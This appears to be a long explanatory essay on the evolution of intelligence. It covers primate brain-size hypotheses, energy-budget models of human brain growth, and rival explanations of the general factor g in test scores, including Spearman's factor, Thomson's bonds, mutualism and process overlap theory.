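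Improvising also relies on facts that are true only locally or temporarily, which is risky. The belief that the mushrooms are edible may be true in one wood and fatally wrong three miles away. Cosmides and Tooby therefore propose that the mind labels information with where it applies, who believes it, and whether it is imagined, a system they call *scope syntax*. It lets a parent imagine a toddler reaching for a knife on the edge of the counter, and move the knife, without believing that the child has been hurt. They admit that nobody has a full account of how improvisational intelligence evolved or works.

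In 1987 Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore proposed that humans occupy a *cognitive niche*, in which they live by working out how things behave and using that knowledge to get what they need. For example, !Kung San hunters in southern Africa poison their arrows with the larvae of a local beetle. Few people have ever lived near that beetle, so selection could not have built a special mechanism for using it. Such methods are also hard for prey to resist, because a hunter can invent a new trap in a day, while an antelope's defences take many generations to evolve. Steven Pinker (2010) added that language and cooperation make such knowledge more valuable, since people can share it easily. He also suggested that metaphor lets people apply old ways of thinking about space and force to abstract subjects.

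If this is right, adaptation to a niche gave humans a general ability, because the human niche consists largely of improvised problem solving. The second step of the niche argument, that selection produces specialised solutions, would then fail for humans, the species that matters most to the argument.

Other species may have moved partway in the same direction. Chiappe and MacDonald cite experiments in which the biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. Some ravens reached it by repeatedly pulling up the string with the beak and holding it with a foot. Heinrich credited them with insight because they did it quickly and with little trial and error. But each pull brings the meat closer, so the birds may have been rewarded as they went.

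In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues instead that children build many specialised mechanisms through cultural learning. Reading is the clearest case. Practised readers have an area of the brain that responds strongly to written words, yet writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read. Heyes extends the idea to imitation, to understanding other minds and, more controversially, to language. She argues that children mainly inherit an interest in faces and voices, a tolerant temperament, and powerful versions of learning processes that other animals share. Burkart and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, likewise distinguish modules that develop automatically from those that learning produces. A specialised skill in an adult is therefore weak evidence that evolution built a mechanism for it.

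### Kanazawa's module for new problems

In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), Satoshi Kanazawa accepts massive modularity and tries to fit general intelligence into it as one more module. He complains that Cosmides and Tooby never explain how bundling narrow mechanisms produces a broad one. He proposes that general intelligence evolved for rare emergencies that no other module could handle, such as a lightning fire near the camp or a flood that cut someone off from the group. In his view, it now seems to matter everywhere only because people have surrounded themselves with things that did not exist 10,000 years ago.

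This predicts that people with high test scores will be better at new kinds of problem but no better at ancient ones, such as finding a mate or catching a cheat. The results from the Wason task are mixed. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* reports that people's success on a social version did not depend on their general mental capacity, and that doing a second task at the same time did not make them worse. But a study described in Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* found that people with higher general intelligence were more accurate on both social and arbitrary rules.

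Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, object that Kanazawa misunderstands *g*, which describes differences between people, whereas a module is a mechanism inside each person. They compare *g* with birth weight. Differences in birth weight might help explain differences in health, athletic ability and survival, but nobody has a birth-weight organ that produces these things. Penke, Borsboom and colleagues (2011) later rejected both of Kanazawa's main claims, that *g* is an adaptation and that it is adapted to novelty.

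Even without the confusion about *g*, calling novelty a domain is odd, because new problems have little in common except being new. A mechanism that could handle a fire, a flood and a famine would be domain-general.

A deeper puzzle is how selection could produce such a mechanism, since selection works on recurring conditions and a new problem has not occurred before. Kanazawa thinks ancestral life was extremely stable, with only occasional surprises. Chiappe and MacDonald think the climate changed often and unpredictably, sometimes within decades, which would have made flexibility far more valuable. But Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, argues that neither account addresses the puzzle. He suggests that general intelligence is an adaptation to abstract relations that recur even when the things related are new. Fires and floods differ in most ways, but both have causes and effects.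 This resembles Macphail's reason for expecting a general capacity in all vertebrates.

### From specialised parts to narrow minds

Two premises in this debate give good reasons to expect specialised parts: conflicting problems need different solutions, and some useful information is missing from any single lifetime. Neither establishes which parts evolved. *How (not) to bring psychology and biology together* argues that explaining why a behaviour evolved almost never entails that one particular mechanism produces it. For example, several different mechanisms could have kept people from poisoning themselves.

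None of the premises shows that a mind with specialised parts must be narrow in what it can do. The bones, tendons and muscles of a hand each have a limited job, yet a hand can grip a stone, a pen or a violin bow. A mind's range similarly depends on how well its parts work together. Cosmides and Tooby do expect a limit, because they think people improvise by recombining familiar elements and so should get stuck when the elements themselves are completely new. Such a mind could be very general without being able to solve every possible problem.

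## Why primates evolved large brains: social, ecological and dietary explanations

Primates have large brains for their size, and biologists have argued for half a century about why those brains evolved. The answer matters to the niche argument. If monkeys and apes evolved large brains to keep track of their companions, or to remember where fruit ripens, the resulting ability could be specialized for that task, as the chickadee's memory for its caches seems to be. But the same pressure could also have produced a general ability that the animals then used on other problems.

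Primate brains vary from under 2 grams in a mouse lemur to as much as 450 in a chimpanzee and 1,300 to 1,400 in a human, according to the anthropologist Alex DeCasien's *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* (2017). Most of this variation is associated with body size, so researchers usually study *relative brain size*, which is how much larger a brain is than expected for the animal's weight. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) reports that the human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's resting energy in adults and about 66 per cent at its peak in childhood. Any explanation of large brains must identify a benefit that outweighs this energy use, or a new way of supplying the energy.

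### What each explanation predicts

In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that finding food is too easy to explain how clever monkeys and apes are. He thought their hardest problems come from one another, since companions can deceive them or change sides. This idea became the *social brain hypothesis*, which predicts larger brains in species with larger or more complicated groups. The psychologist Robin Dunbar tested it in 1992 on 38 genera (groups of closely related species). He used the *neocortex ratio*, which is the size of the neocortex (a region involved in learning and memory) divided by the size of the rest of the brain. Genera with higher ratios lived in larger groups, but the ratio had no relation to the share of fruit in their diet.

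Dunbar then extended his line to the human neocortex ratio and got a group size of about 150. This figure, now called *Dunbar's number*, was his estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain. But it is an extrapolation, because the human ratio is higher than that of any other primate, and Dunbar's calculation gave a range from about 100 to 230. In 2021 Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind repeated the exercise with newer data and methods. Their averages ranged from 16 to 109, with margins of error as wide as 4 to 520, and they concluded that naming any one number was futile. People may still have some limit of this kind, but it can't be determined from the brains of other primates.

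Ecological hypotheses attribute the evolution of large brains to the difficulty of getting food. Leaves are everywhere, but ripe fruit appears in scattered trees for short periods, so an animal that lives on it benefits from remembering where and when to look. *ASPM and the Evolution of Cerebral Cortical Size* compares two monkeys of similar size in Costa Rica. Spider monkeys can spend 78 per cent of their foraging time on fruit, and howler monkeys can spend 77 per cent of theirs on leaves. Spider monkeys have relatively large brains and do well on memory tests. Extracting food may also take skill. Squirrel monkeys pick insects off exposed surfaces, while capuchins, which often feed in the same places, spend about half the day finding and extracting hidden food. These hypotheses predict that brain size will vary with diet or with the size of the home range, the area an animal regularly uses.

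Fruit also provides more energy than leaves, which may matter more for brain evolution than the mental challenge of foraging for it. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler pointed out that humans do not have an unusually high resting metabolism, despite their large brains. Their *expensive-tissue hypothesis* was that better food allowed our ancestors to manage with a smaller gut, which also uses a lot of energy, and that the energy saved went to the brain. If so, species with larger brains should have smaller guts. Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler tested this in 2011 on 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. After adjusting for fat-free body weight, they found that species with larger brains did not tend to have smaller guts. This is strong evidence against a direct trade-off between the two organs. Diet could still limit brain size, because animals can also save energy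 in other ways, such as growing or reproducing more slowly.

According to the *cognitive buffer hypothesis*, a large brain helps an animal survive changing conditions by letting it find solutions its ancestors never needed. The hypothesis predicts larger brains in unpredictable environments and implies that selection acts directly on a general ability. Critics object that a large brain takes so long to become a net benefit that only long-lived animals can evolve one. Octopuses are hard to reconcile with this objection, because most have short lives and many predators, yet they have some of the largest brains of any invertebrate.

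The *cultural intelligence hypothesis* combines social and ecological explanations. In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) describes it as the idea that humans evolved such large brains because they learn from one another how to deal with their environment. Burkart and colleagues also use it to explain general intelligence in other animals. The hypothesis predicts larger brains in species that learn a lot from companions, but it cannot explain all large brains, since most octopuses live alone and have nobody to learn from.

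### Why the comparisons disagree

DeCasien took up the subject as a doctoral student after noticing that two studies contradicted each other. A 2006 study reported the largest relative brains in monogamous primates, while a 2007 study reported them in primates that live and mate in groups of several males and several females. Both sets of researchers counted their result as support for the social brain hypothesis. Nobody had settled in advance which kind of society is more demanding, so either result could count as support, which makes the hypothesis hard to test.

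*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared 144 species, while most earlier studies had used fewer than 50. It also used a form of regression that allows for shared ancestry. Chimpanzees and bonobos, for example, both have large brains partly because they inherited them from the same ancestor, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, and neither group size nor the type of social or mating system predicted brain size.

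Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, applied the same kind of regression to two collections of field data, each covering roughly a hundred species. Home range appeared in all seven of their best-fitting models and group size in only two. Body size alone accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in brain size in one collection and 73 per cent in the other. Adding group size, home range, diet, daytime activity and life on the ground together raised these figures only to 80 and 75 per cent.

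Grabowski and colleagues found that both diet and social life affected brain size across 128 species. Leaf eaters had smaller brains, and shifts to more complex mating systems tended to go with larger ones. Diet, mating system and group size together accounted for about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. This only partly supports Dunbar, because group size itself had a slight negative effect. *Why big brains?* (2021) also linked brain size to both diet and social life in primates, but to ecology in carnivores.

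Some of the disagreement comes from the field data, which researchers collected in different places and by different methods. Powell and colleagues used the same species and brain measurements with each of their two collections of field data, yet found that brain size was linked to diet in one and to home range in the other. When they kept only the species in a set of brain measurements published in 1981, the best model for both collections included group size. Dunbar had taken his neocortex ratios from that set, so his result may partly reflect which species anatomists happened to have dissected.

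Uncertainty about the evolutionary tree causes less trouble. Powell's team repeated the main analysis across 1,000 possible trees and reached the same conclusions. How the statistics represent evolution along the tree matters more. The usual method treats every species as fully adapted to its present way of life, even if it adopted that life recently. Grabowski's team instead estimated how quickly brains approach the size that suits a given diet and mating system. Across primates as a whole, the estimated rate was so slow that many species would still be far from that size.

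Fruit-eating primates have larger brains than leaf-eating ones. DeCasien suggests this is because fruit is harder to find and open, and also because it supplies more energy. In Grabowski's analysis, the difference comes more from leaf eaters evolving smaller brains than from fruit eaters evolving larger ones, perhaps because a gut that can digest leaves uses energy that would otherwise go to the brain. If so, diet affected brain size mainly through energy supply, although Navarrete's team found no general trade-off between gut and brain.

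Researchers studying the same animals can also reach opposite conclusions because they measure the brain differently. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 published analyses and found that social life was consistently associated with absolute brain size and with the neocortex, and diet with relative brain size. Both measures seem reasonable, since absolute size may better indicate what a brain can do, and relative size the demands it places on the body.

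Diet and social life may also have played different parts. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), Dunbar argues that primate brains grew in species that came to rely on large groups for protection from predators, but could grow that much only with a diet richer in fruit. That would explain why researchers keep finding evidence for both social and dietary explanations. But in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017), Dunbar and Shultz acknowledged that virtually all the evidence is correlational. Brains that grew for some other reason could have made it possible to live in large groups or find scattered fruit.

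### Tracking foragers, testing macaques and comparing genes

If selection enlarged brains by rewarding efficient foraging, larger-brained animals should take better routes to fruit. Hirsch, Kays and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter foragers do not forage smarter*, tested this on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, where several mammals depend heavily on one kind of tree for part of the year. The team mapped nearly all the fruit by photographing the island with drones while the trees were in purple flower. They then used data from tracking collars on 42 capuchins, spider monkeys, kinkajous and coatis. Kinkajous and coatis are relatives of the raccoon and have much smaller brains for their size than the two monkeys. A capuchin's brain is about four times as large as expected for a mammal of its weight, while a coati's is barely larger than expected.

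The researchers divided the time an animal was active in the fruit trees each day by the distance it travelled. They found no evidence that the monkeys were more efficient than the coatis and kinkajous. The averages were about 39 minutes per kilometre for both coatis and spider monkeys, 26 for kinkajous and 24 for capuchins. Correcting for other fruit in the animals' diets puts the spider monkeys ahead of the coatis but leaves the capuchins last, although they have the largest brains for their size.

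This weakens the claim that large brains evolved because they shorten the route to fruit. It is weaker evidence against the ecological hypotheses as a group, partly because four species are a small sample. Capuchins also spend much of their day looking for hidden food, and the distance they walk for insects lowers their score. All four species visited more of the fruit trees than they would have by moving at random, so the task may not need a large brain. Knowing when a tree will fruit, or how to open its fruit, could be harder. *Where and what?* (2019) linked fruit eating with more efficient foraging in three semi-free-ranging primates, but it compared diets, whereas Hirsch's team compared animals with different-sized brains eating the same fruit.

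Schwob and colleagues (2025) compared rhesus and Barbary macaques and found no difference in social understanding. According to Leadbeater and Thornton, they used a battery of tests, so the result does not depend on a single task. It bears on the social hypothesis because it counts against the idea that stricter and more tolerant societies sharpen different social skills. It is much weaker evidence about group size, the variable in Dunbar's regressions. The two species are also close relatives, and both may have inherited their abilities from an ancestor whose society resembled neither of theirs.

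Teja and colleagues (2025) compared genes across 50 primates and found some linked to both brain size and diet, many of them involved in metabolism or the development of the nervous system. Using *path analysis*, a statistical method for comparing possible orders of cause and effect, they concluded that changes in diet quality had led to stronger selection on genes that alter relative brain size. This is better evidence about the direction of cause than a simple correlation, but the method can only compare causes that the researchers include. The analysis also does not separate the two roles of diet, because the hypothesis they tested is a loop in which cleverer animals find better food and better food supports larger brains.

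### A model of the brain's energy budget

Comparisons between living primates are a poor guide to our evolutionary history, because only one lineage evolved a brain of human size. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) therefore tried to reproduce that history by simulating a population of females on a computer.

1. Each female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A kilogram of brain costs about ten times as much to maintain as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue.
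2. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning skills and remembering them.
3. Skills bring in more energy by helping her solve problems. She may face nature alone, face it with a partner, compete with another individual, or join a partner in competing with another pair.
4. Her genes control how she divides her energy at each age, and selection favours the divisions that leave the most offspring.
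5. The researchers vary the share of each kind of problem and see what size of adult brain and body evolves.

The model best matched real women, with a brain of about 1.3 kilograms, when 60 per cent of the problems were ecological, 30 per cent were cooperative, 10 per cent were competitive between groups and none were competitive between individuals. These percentages describe how the simulated females obtain their energy, not how much each kind of problem contributed to the size of the human brain. Cooperation makes brains smaller in the model, because a female can rely on her partner's skill and put less energy into developing her own. With competition, each female gains less from her own skill as her rivals become more skilful, so the population may stop putting energy into brains and reproduce early instead. Ecological problems do not become harder as females become more skilful, so skill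 at solving them keeps its value.

But ecological problems were not enough. Human-sized brains evolved in the model only when extra skill continued to bring large benefits to females who were already highly skilled. The researchers suggest that culture could have this effect, because a skilled person in a society with accumulated knowledge still has more to learn. But McElreath notes that the model does not include cultural dynamics, so this suggestion remains speculation.

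The researchers found these shares by searching for the values that produced the right adult brain and body, not by measuring how our ancestors lived. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) lists 26 parameters, of which 12 have values estimated from data. The model also reproduces a long childhood and an adolescence at roughly the right ages, which gives it some credibility, but the researchers had adjusted five other parameters by hand to fit human growth. It fits the fossil record less well. Simulated Neanderthals reach their final brain size about 1.1 million years after starting from a much smaller-brained ancestor, far earlier than real ones did, and the simulated brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling.

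The 2018 model calculated only the end point of evolution. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, followed the changes along the way, which allowed him to separate the traits that selection favours directly from those that change along with them. In the model, everyone of a given age has the same chance of survival, and fertility depends only on the number of mature egg follicles in the ovaries. Selection therefore acts directly on follicles and on nothing else. For each age, leaving out a factor for how often mutations arise, the brain changes according to

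change in brain size = Σ (genetic covariance of brain size with follicle count) × (selection on follicle count),

where the sum runs over all the ages at which a female might have follicles. The covariance measures how far the same genetic changes affect both traits. If it is zero at every age, brain size does not evolve. When the simulated females face many ecological problems and extra skill keeps paying, genes that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life, and the brain grows. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles conclude that the large human brain is, in the model, a by-product of selection for fertility.

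In this model, a brain can help its owner only by bringing in energy, which the researchers count as an indirect effect. In the same sense, a gull's wings would be a by-product if their only use were to bring in food for making eggs. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles accept that the lack of direct selection on the brain follows from their assumptions about survival and fertility, and they plan versions of the model in which cognitive ability affects survival.

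When the analysis also included the indirect effects, a larger brain increased fitness early in the simulated history but slightly reduced it towards the end. A somewhat smaller brain would then have been better, but it did not evolve because the genes in the model control how a female divides her energy and cannot adjust her brain size separately. If real development imposes similar limits, the human brain need not be the best size for any problem.

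### Special tools or a general ability

A larger brain could improve particular abilities, or it could improve learning and planning in general. Some studies find that larger-brained species do better on tests, but this does not show why their brains grew, and most of the proposed causes are compatible with either possibility.

A demanding social life might favour a specialised memory for kinship and rank, which would not help an animal open a nut. But outwitting a rival also takes planning and self-control, and Humphrey thought that people apply their social intelligence to non-social problems. In TheScienceBreaker, DeCasien suggests nearly the reverse for humans. Skill at hunting and cooking may have come first, and the brain changes it brought may later have supported complex social skills. The two accounts differ on which pressure came first, but both depend on abilities being useful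 beyond the problem they evolved to solve.

Foraging for fruit is more likely to have produced a specialised ability, since it could favour a memory for places like the chickadee's. If so, we would expect growth mainly in the brain regions that handle places, and whole-brain size would be the wrong measure. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* makes a similar case for studying regions separately. But even a regional difference may not identify a narrow ability. An earlier study by the same researchers examined a region that helps animals weigh the value of options, which is useful for choosing both fruit trees and allies.

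If diet mattered mainly as a source of energy, it explains how some primates could sustain large brains but not what they used them for. The cognitive buffer and cultural hypotheses explain broad abilities more directly, because selection cannot produce a separate ability for every new kind of drought or every custom a group may invent. Learning from others could still depend on some specialised traits, such as the inherited interest in faces that Heyes describes.

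González-Forero's models cannot show whether selection favours general or specialised abilities, because they assume a general ability from the start. Each simulated female has a single level of skill, measured in units of information, which she uses both to find food and to compete with rivals. In adults this level is proportional to brain size. A fairer test would model separate skills for ecological and social challenges, each with its own energy requirements. If females with one shared skill then had more offspring than those with two specialised ones, that would count against the niche argument's second step, that selection produces specialised solutions.

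## The general factor in human test scores and what could cause it

Unlike González-Forero's simulated females, real people are better at some kinds of problem than others. Even so, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. The factor that summarises this pattern, *g*, may measure a general ability inside each person, but several models of the mind that contain no general ability produce the same pattern of scores.

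### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman found the pattern while studying whether children with sharper senses were also cleverer. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he described tests at two schools. At a village school in Berkshire, 24 children had to tell apart nearly equal tones, shades and weights, and he compared their results with ratings of their cleverness and common sense. For 33 boys at a preparatory school, he used examination ranks in four subjects, adjusted for age, together with a pitch test and a ranking for musical talent. Of these boys, 22 took music lessons.

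At the preparatory school, every measure correlated positively with every other. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) The highest correlation was 0.83, between classics and French, and the lowest was 0.40, between pitch and music. Even music and mathematics correlated at 0.51. Classics generally had the strongest correlations with the other measures, followed by French, English and mathematics. Spearman concluded that all intellectual work draws on one common function, but that some kinds draw on it more than others.

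Spearman then claimed more than his data supported. Unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are, so he estimated what the correlations would be with perfect measurement. His corrected correlation between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination was 1.01 at one school and 1.04 at the other. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the correction was evidently imprecise. But a second method gave slightly lower figures, the averages came to almost exactly 1, and Spearman concluded that the two abilities were the same. His own data also contained an exception to the single common function, because Latin translation and Latin grammar had something in common that French prose and dictation did not share.

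### How far the pattern extends

Later research confirmed the positive correlations and found many more exceptions like the Latin one. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a survey of more than 460 data sets, which Burkart and colleagues consider the main reason most researchers now accept *g*. Tests of related skills correlate more closely than tests of unrelated ones, so psychologists arrange abilities in a hierarchy. *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions* (Geary, 2025) gives arithmetic and geometry as examples of narrow abilities within a broad mathematical ability. Other broad abilities include *fluid intelligence* (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and *crystallised intelligence* (the use of acquired knowledge). The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and *g* is at the top of the hierarchy.

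*g* typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in test scores according to Burkart and colleagues, and for 40 to 60 per cent according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. The rest comes from broad and narrow abilities and from measurement error, so two people with the same *g* can have quite different strengths.

Any broad selection of tests seems to give nearly the same *g*, and so to rank people on it in much the same way, but a narrow selection may not. Wendy Johnson and colleagues checked this in *Just One g* (2004) by giving 436 adults three test batteries. The *g* factors from the three correlated at 0.99 or higher. They repeated this with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen, and nearly all the correlations were at least 0.95. The exceptions, one as low as 0.77, involved a battery with only four tests, all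 similar.

*g* also predicts people's school results, jobs and health, and Burkart and colleagues report that it generally does so better than any specific ability alone. In *Intelligence and School Grades* (2015), Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence scores and grades, after correcting for measurement error and for samples that covered too narrow a range of ability. The standard estimate for job performance was long 0.51, but Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), after finding that earlier researchers had overcorrected. Squaring these correlations shows that scores account for about 29 per cent of the variation in grades and 10 per cent of the variation in job performance. Test scores are more useful for predicting averages across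 many people than for predicting any one person's career.

### Two explanations for one table

In the simplest version of Spearman's theory, a person's score on test *i* is

score*ᵢ* = *λᵢg* + *eᵢ*,

where *g* is the person's general ability, *λᵢ* (the test's *loading*) is how strongly the test depends on it, and *eᵢ* is everything specific to that test, including luck. All scores and *g* are on a scale with the same spread. Because the specific parts are unrelated to one another, two tests can correlate only through *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

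Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on *g*, pattern puzzles 0.7, arithmetic 0.6 and memory span 0.5. Vocabulary and puzzles then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The four squared loadings average 0.435, so *g* accounts for 43.5 per cent of the variation, about as much as in real test batteries. Vocabulary's correlation with arithmetic is 1.2 times its correlation with memory span, and the same ratio holds for puzzles. Spearman treated this proportionality as the sign of a general factor.

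The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores could pass Spearman's check for a general factor even when there was none. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he let dice stand for the causes of test scores. Each imaginary boy took ten tests, and his score on each was the total of a certain set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test. The other 36 counted towards several, but none counted towards more than five, so there was no general factor. Thomson and his students threw all the dice again for each of 36 boys, then applied Spearman's check. It should give a value of 1 if there is a general factor, and it averaged 1.04 across the four pairs of tests that qualified.

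Thomson had chosen this arrangement carefully, but he later found that chance could produce the same effect. Imagine that the mind contains *N* independent elements, which Thomson called *bonds*. They could be habits, pieces of knowledge or small brain processes, and each is stronger in some people than in others. Every test draws on a random selection of them. If one test uses a share *p* of the elements and another uses a share *q*, they have *pqN* elements in common on average. Their correlation is this number divided by the square root of the product of the two tests' totals:

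*pqN* / √(*pN* × *qN*) = √(*pq*).

With 100 elements, a vocabulary test with a share of 0.64 uses 64 of them and a puzzle test with a share of 0.49 uses 49. The two tests have about 31.4 elements in common on average, and dividing that by √(64 × 49) = 56 again gives a correlation of 0.56. If arithmetic has a share of 0.36 and memory span has a share of 0.25, the two models agree on every pair of tests.

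| Pair of tests | Spearman: product of loadings | Thomson: root of the product of shares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 0.8 × 0.7 | √(0.64 × 0.49) | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.6 | √(0.64 × 0.36) | 0.48 |
| Vocabulary and memory span | 0.8 × 0.5 | √(0.64 × 0.25) | 0.40 |
| Puzzles and arithmetic | 0.7 × 0.6 | √(0.49 × 0.36) | 0.42 |
| Puzzles and memory span | 0.7 × 0.5 | √(0.49 × 0.25) | 0.35 |
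| Arithmetic and memory span | 0.6 × 0.5 | √(0.36 × 0.25) | 0.30 |

Only about three of the 100 elements would be in all four tests by chance, so the correlations come almost entirely from elements shared by just two or three tests. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, conclude that the two models cannot be told apart statistically, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

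Other evidence counts against Thomson's model. Critics observed that some very narrow tests have high loadings, although the model implies that a narrow test uses few elements and should have a low one. Forward and backward digit span, in which people repeat a list of numbers in its original or reverse order, look closely related but correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, which is hard to explain if every ability uses elements from all over the mind.

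In *A Gaggle of g's* (2025), Gavan Tredoux makes the more basic objection that each of Thomson's elements is already a small piece of general ability, because it can help with any test. The arithmetic partly supports him. The sum of a person's elements correlates with the four tests at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, exactly as *g* does. But a sum of many independent elements is not itself a cause. Two people could have the same total with hardly any strong elements in common, and no single change in the brain would have to raise all the elements at once.

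### Abilities that help one another grow

Thomson's elements never affect one another, but real abilities probably do. A child with a good short-term memory can develop better strategies, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that such *mutualism* could create the positive manifold. They compare the mind to a lake. Lakes with clean water might tend to have more fish and more kinds of plant, and a statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality. An ecologist would more likely explain the pattern by how the parts of the lake support one another.

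Their model borrows an equation from ecology:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*.

Here *xᵢ* is the present level of ability *i*, *aᵢ* is how fast it grows, and *Kᵢ* is the limit it would reach by itself. *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first part describes growth that speeds up and then levels off at *Kᵢ*. The second adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when

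*xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*,

so an ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it receives.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every limit independently, so having a high limit for one ability said nothing about the others, and they set every *M* to 0.05. Solving the 16 equations together gives

*xᵢ* = (*Kᵢ* + 0.2*T*)/1.05,

where *T* is the sum of the person's 16 limits. *T* affects every ability, so people with a high *T* do better at everything. The correlations came out close to 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted the scores well. When the researchers removed the links between abilities, the correlations disappeared. When they divided the abilities into four groups, with stronger links within each group than between them, the simulation produced a hierarchy like Carroll's.

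In this model, one person may have a high *T* because of unusual limits for memory, and another because of unusual limits for language. Geary makes a similar point about brains, suggesting that people may reach similar *g* scores with different combinations of strengths.

Mutualism could explain why test scores at 18 correlate strongly with scores at 11 but hardly at all with scores from the first three years of life. In the model, early scores depend on starting levels and speeds of growth, and the limits on growth matter only later. But tests for infants may simply measure different things from tests for teenagers.

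Better evidence would come from following the same children over time. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese primary school pupils three times and concluded that fluid intelligence and associative learning (the ability to connect pieces of information) strengthened each other. However, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026) reanalysed the study with simulations and judged the evidence insufficient. *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* (2025) notes that many studies of the question have used only two testing dates or small samples. Training one ability and finding that others improved too would be more convincing.

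### Executive processes as a bottleneck

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed *process overlap theory* in 2016. They revived Thomson's idea of overlapping causes and specified some of those causes. In their theory, many tests depend on *executive processes*, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and switching between tasks. Tests also use more specialised processes, such as verbal or spatial ones. The theory doesn't include a general ability, because no single process is needed for every question. Most tests correlate because executive processes are so widely used.

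The theory also holds that strength in one area cannot fully compensate for weakness in another. In a simplified form, the probability that a person answers a verbal question correctly is

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(*b*₁ − *E*)) × 1/(1 + *e*^(*b*₂ − *V*)),

where *E* and *V* are the person's levels on the executive and verbal processes that the question uses, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the difficulties of those two parts. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of managing the executive part and a 90 per cent chance of managing the verbal part has a 45 per cent chance overall. Even perfect verbal ability would raise this only to 50 per cent. The executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck on tests of many kinds.

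Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 independent processes, 50 of them executive. A question on a fluid reasoning test used about 14 executive processes and six others, while a verbal or spatial question used about six executive processes and 14 of its own kind. The usual hierarchical model, with *g* at the top, fitted the resulting scores very well, although the simulation included no general ability. Kovacs and Conway (2019), the theory's founders, conclude that an IQ score is an index of specific abilities. Tredoux quotes Thomson similarly comparing factors to a cost-of-living index, which usefully summarises many prices but does not cause any of them to rise.

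The theory explains some known facts, including why *g* correlates with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. Burkart and colleagues give an average correlation of 0.72, and working memory depends heavily on executive processes. But in the simulation by Conway's team, measures of three executive functions each accounted for a separate part of *g*, and when the team reanalysed data from three earlier studies, only one did. The researchers mainly blame the earlier studies' methods, because tests of attention are often unreliable and seldom isolate one process. They may be right, but for now their best evidence is a simulation built on the theory's own assumptions.

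The theory also needs a more settled account of whether strength in one executive process can make up for weakness in another. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (2021) describes a version in which it cannot, but the simulation by Conway and colleagues adds a person's executive processes together, so one can compensate for another. The two versions make different predictions about someone with, say, excellent concentration who finds it hard to switch between tasks.

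### What genetic studies add

Genetic differences account for a substantial part of the variation in *g*, and many of them affect several abilities. In *A General Dimension of Genetic Sharing Across Diverse Cognitive Traits*, Javier de la Fuente and colleagues (2021) examined seven tests from the UK Biobank, a large health study. A general genetic factor accounted for an average of about 58 per cent of the genetic variation in each test, with a range from 9 to 95 per cent.

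This makes it hard to dismiss *g* as a product of schooling or of how psychologists write tests, but it does not show that genes act on a single general ability. In the mutualism simulation, a gene that directly raised one ability's limit by 1 would raise that ability by about 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by about 0.19, so a geneticist would find that it affected all 16. In Thomson's model, a gene that strengthened one element would improve every test that used it. All these theories predict a general genetic factor, so finding one does little to decide between them.

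### Differences between people and the design of a mind

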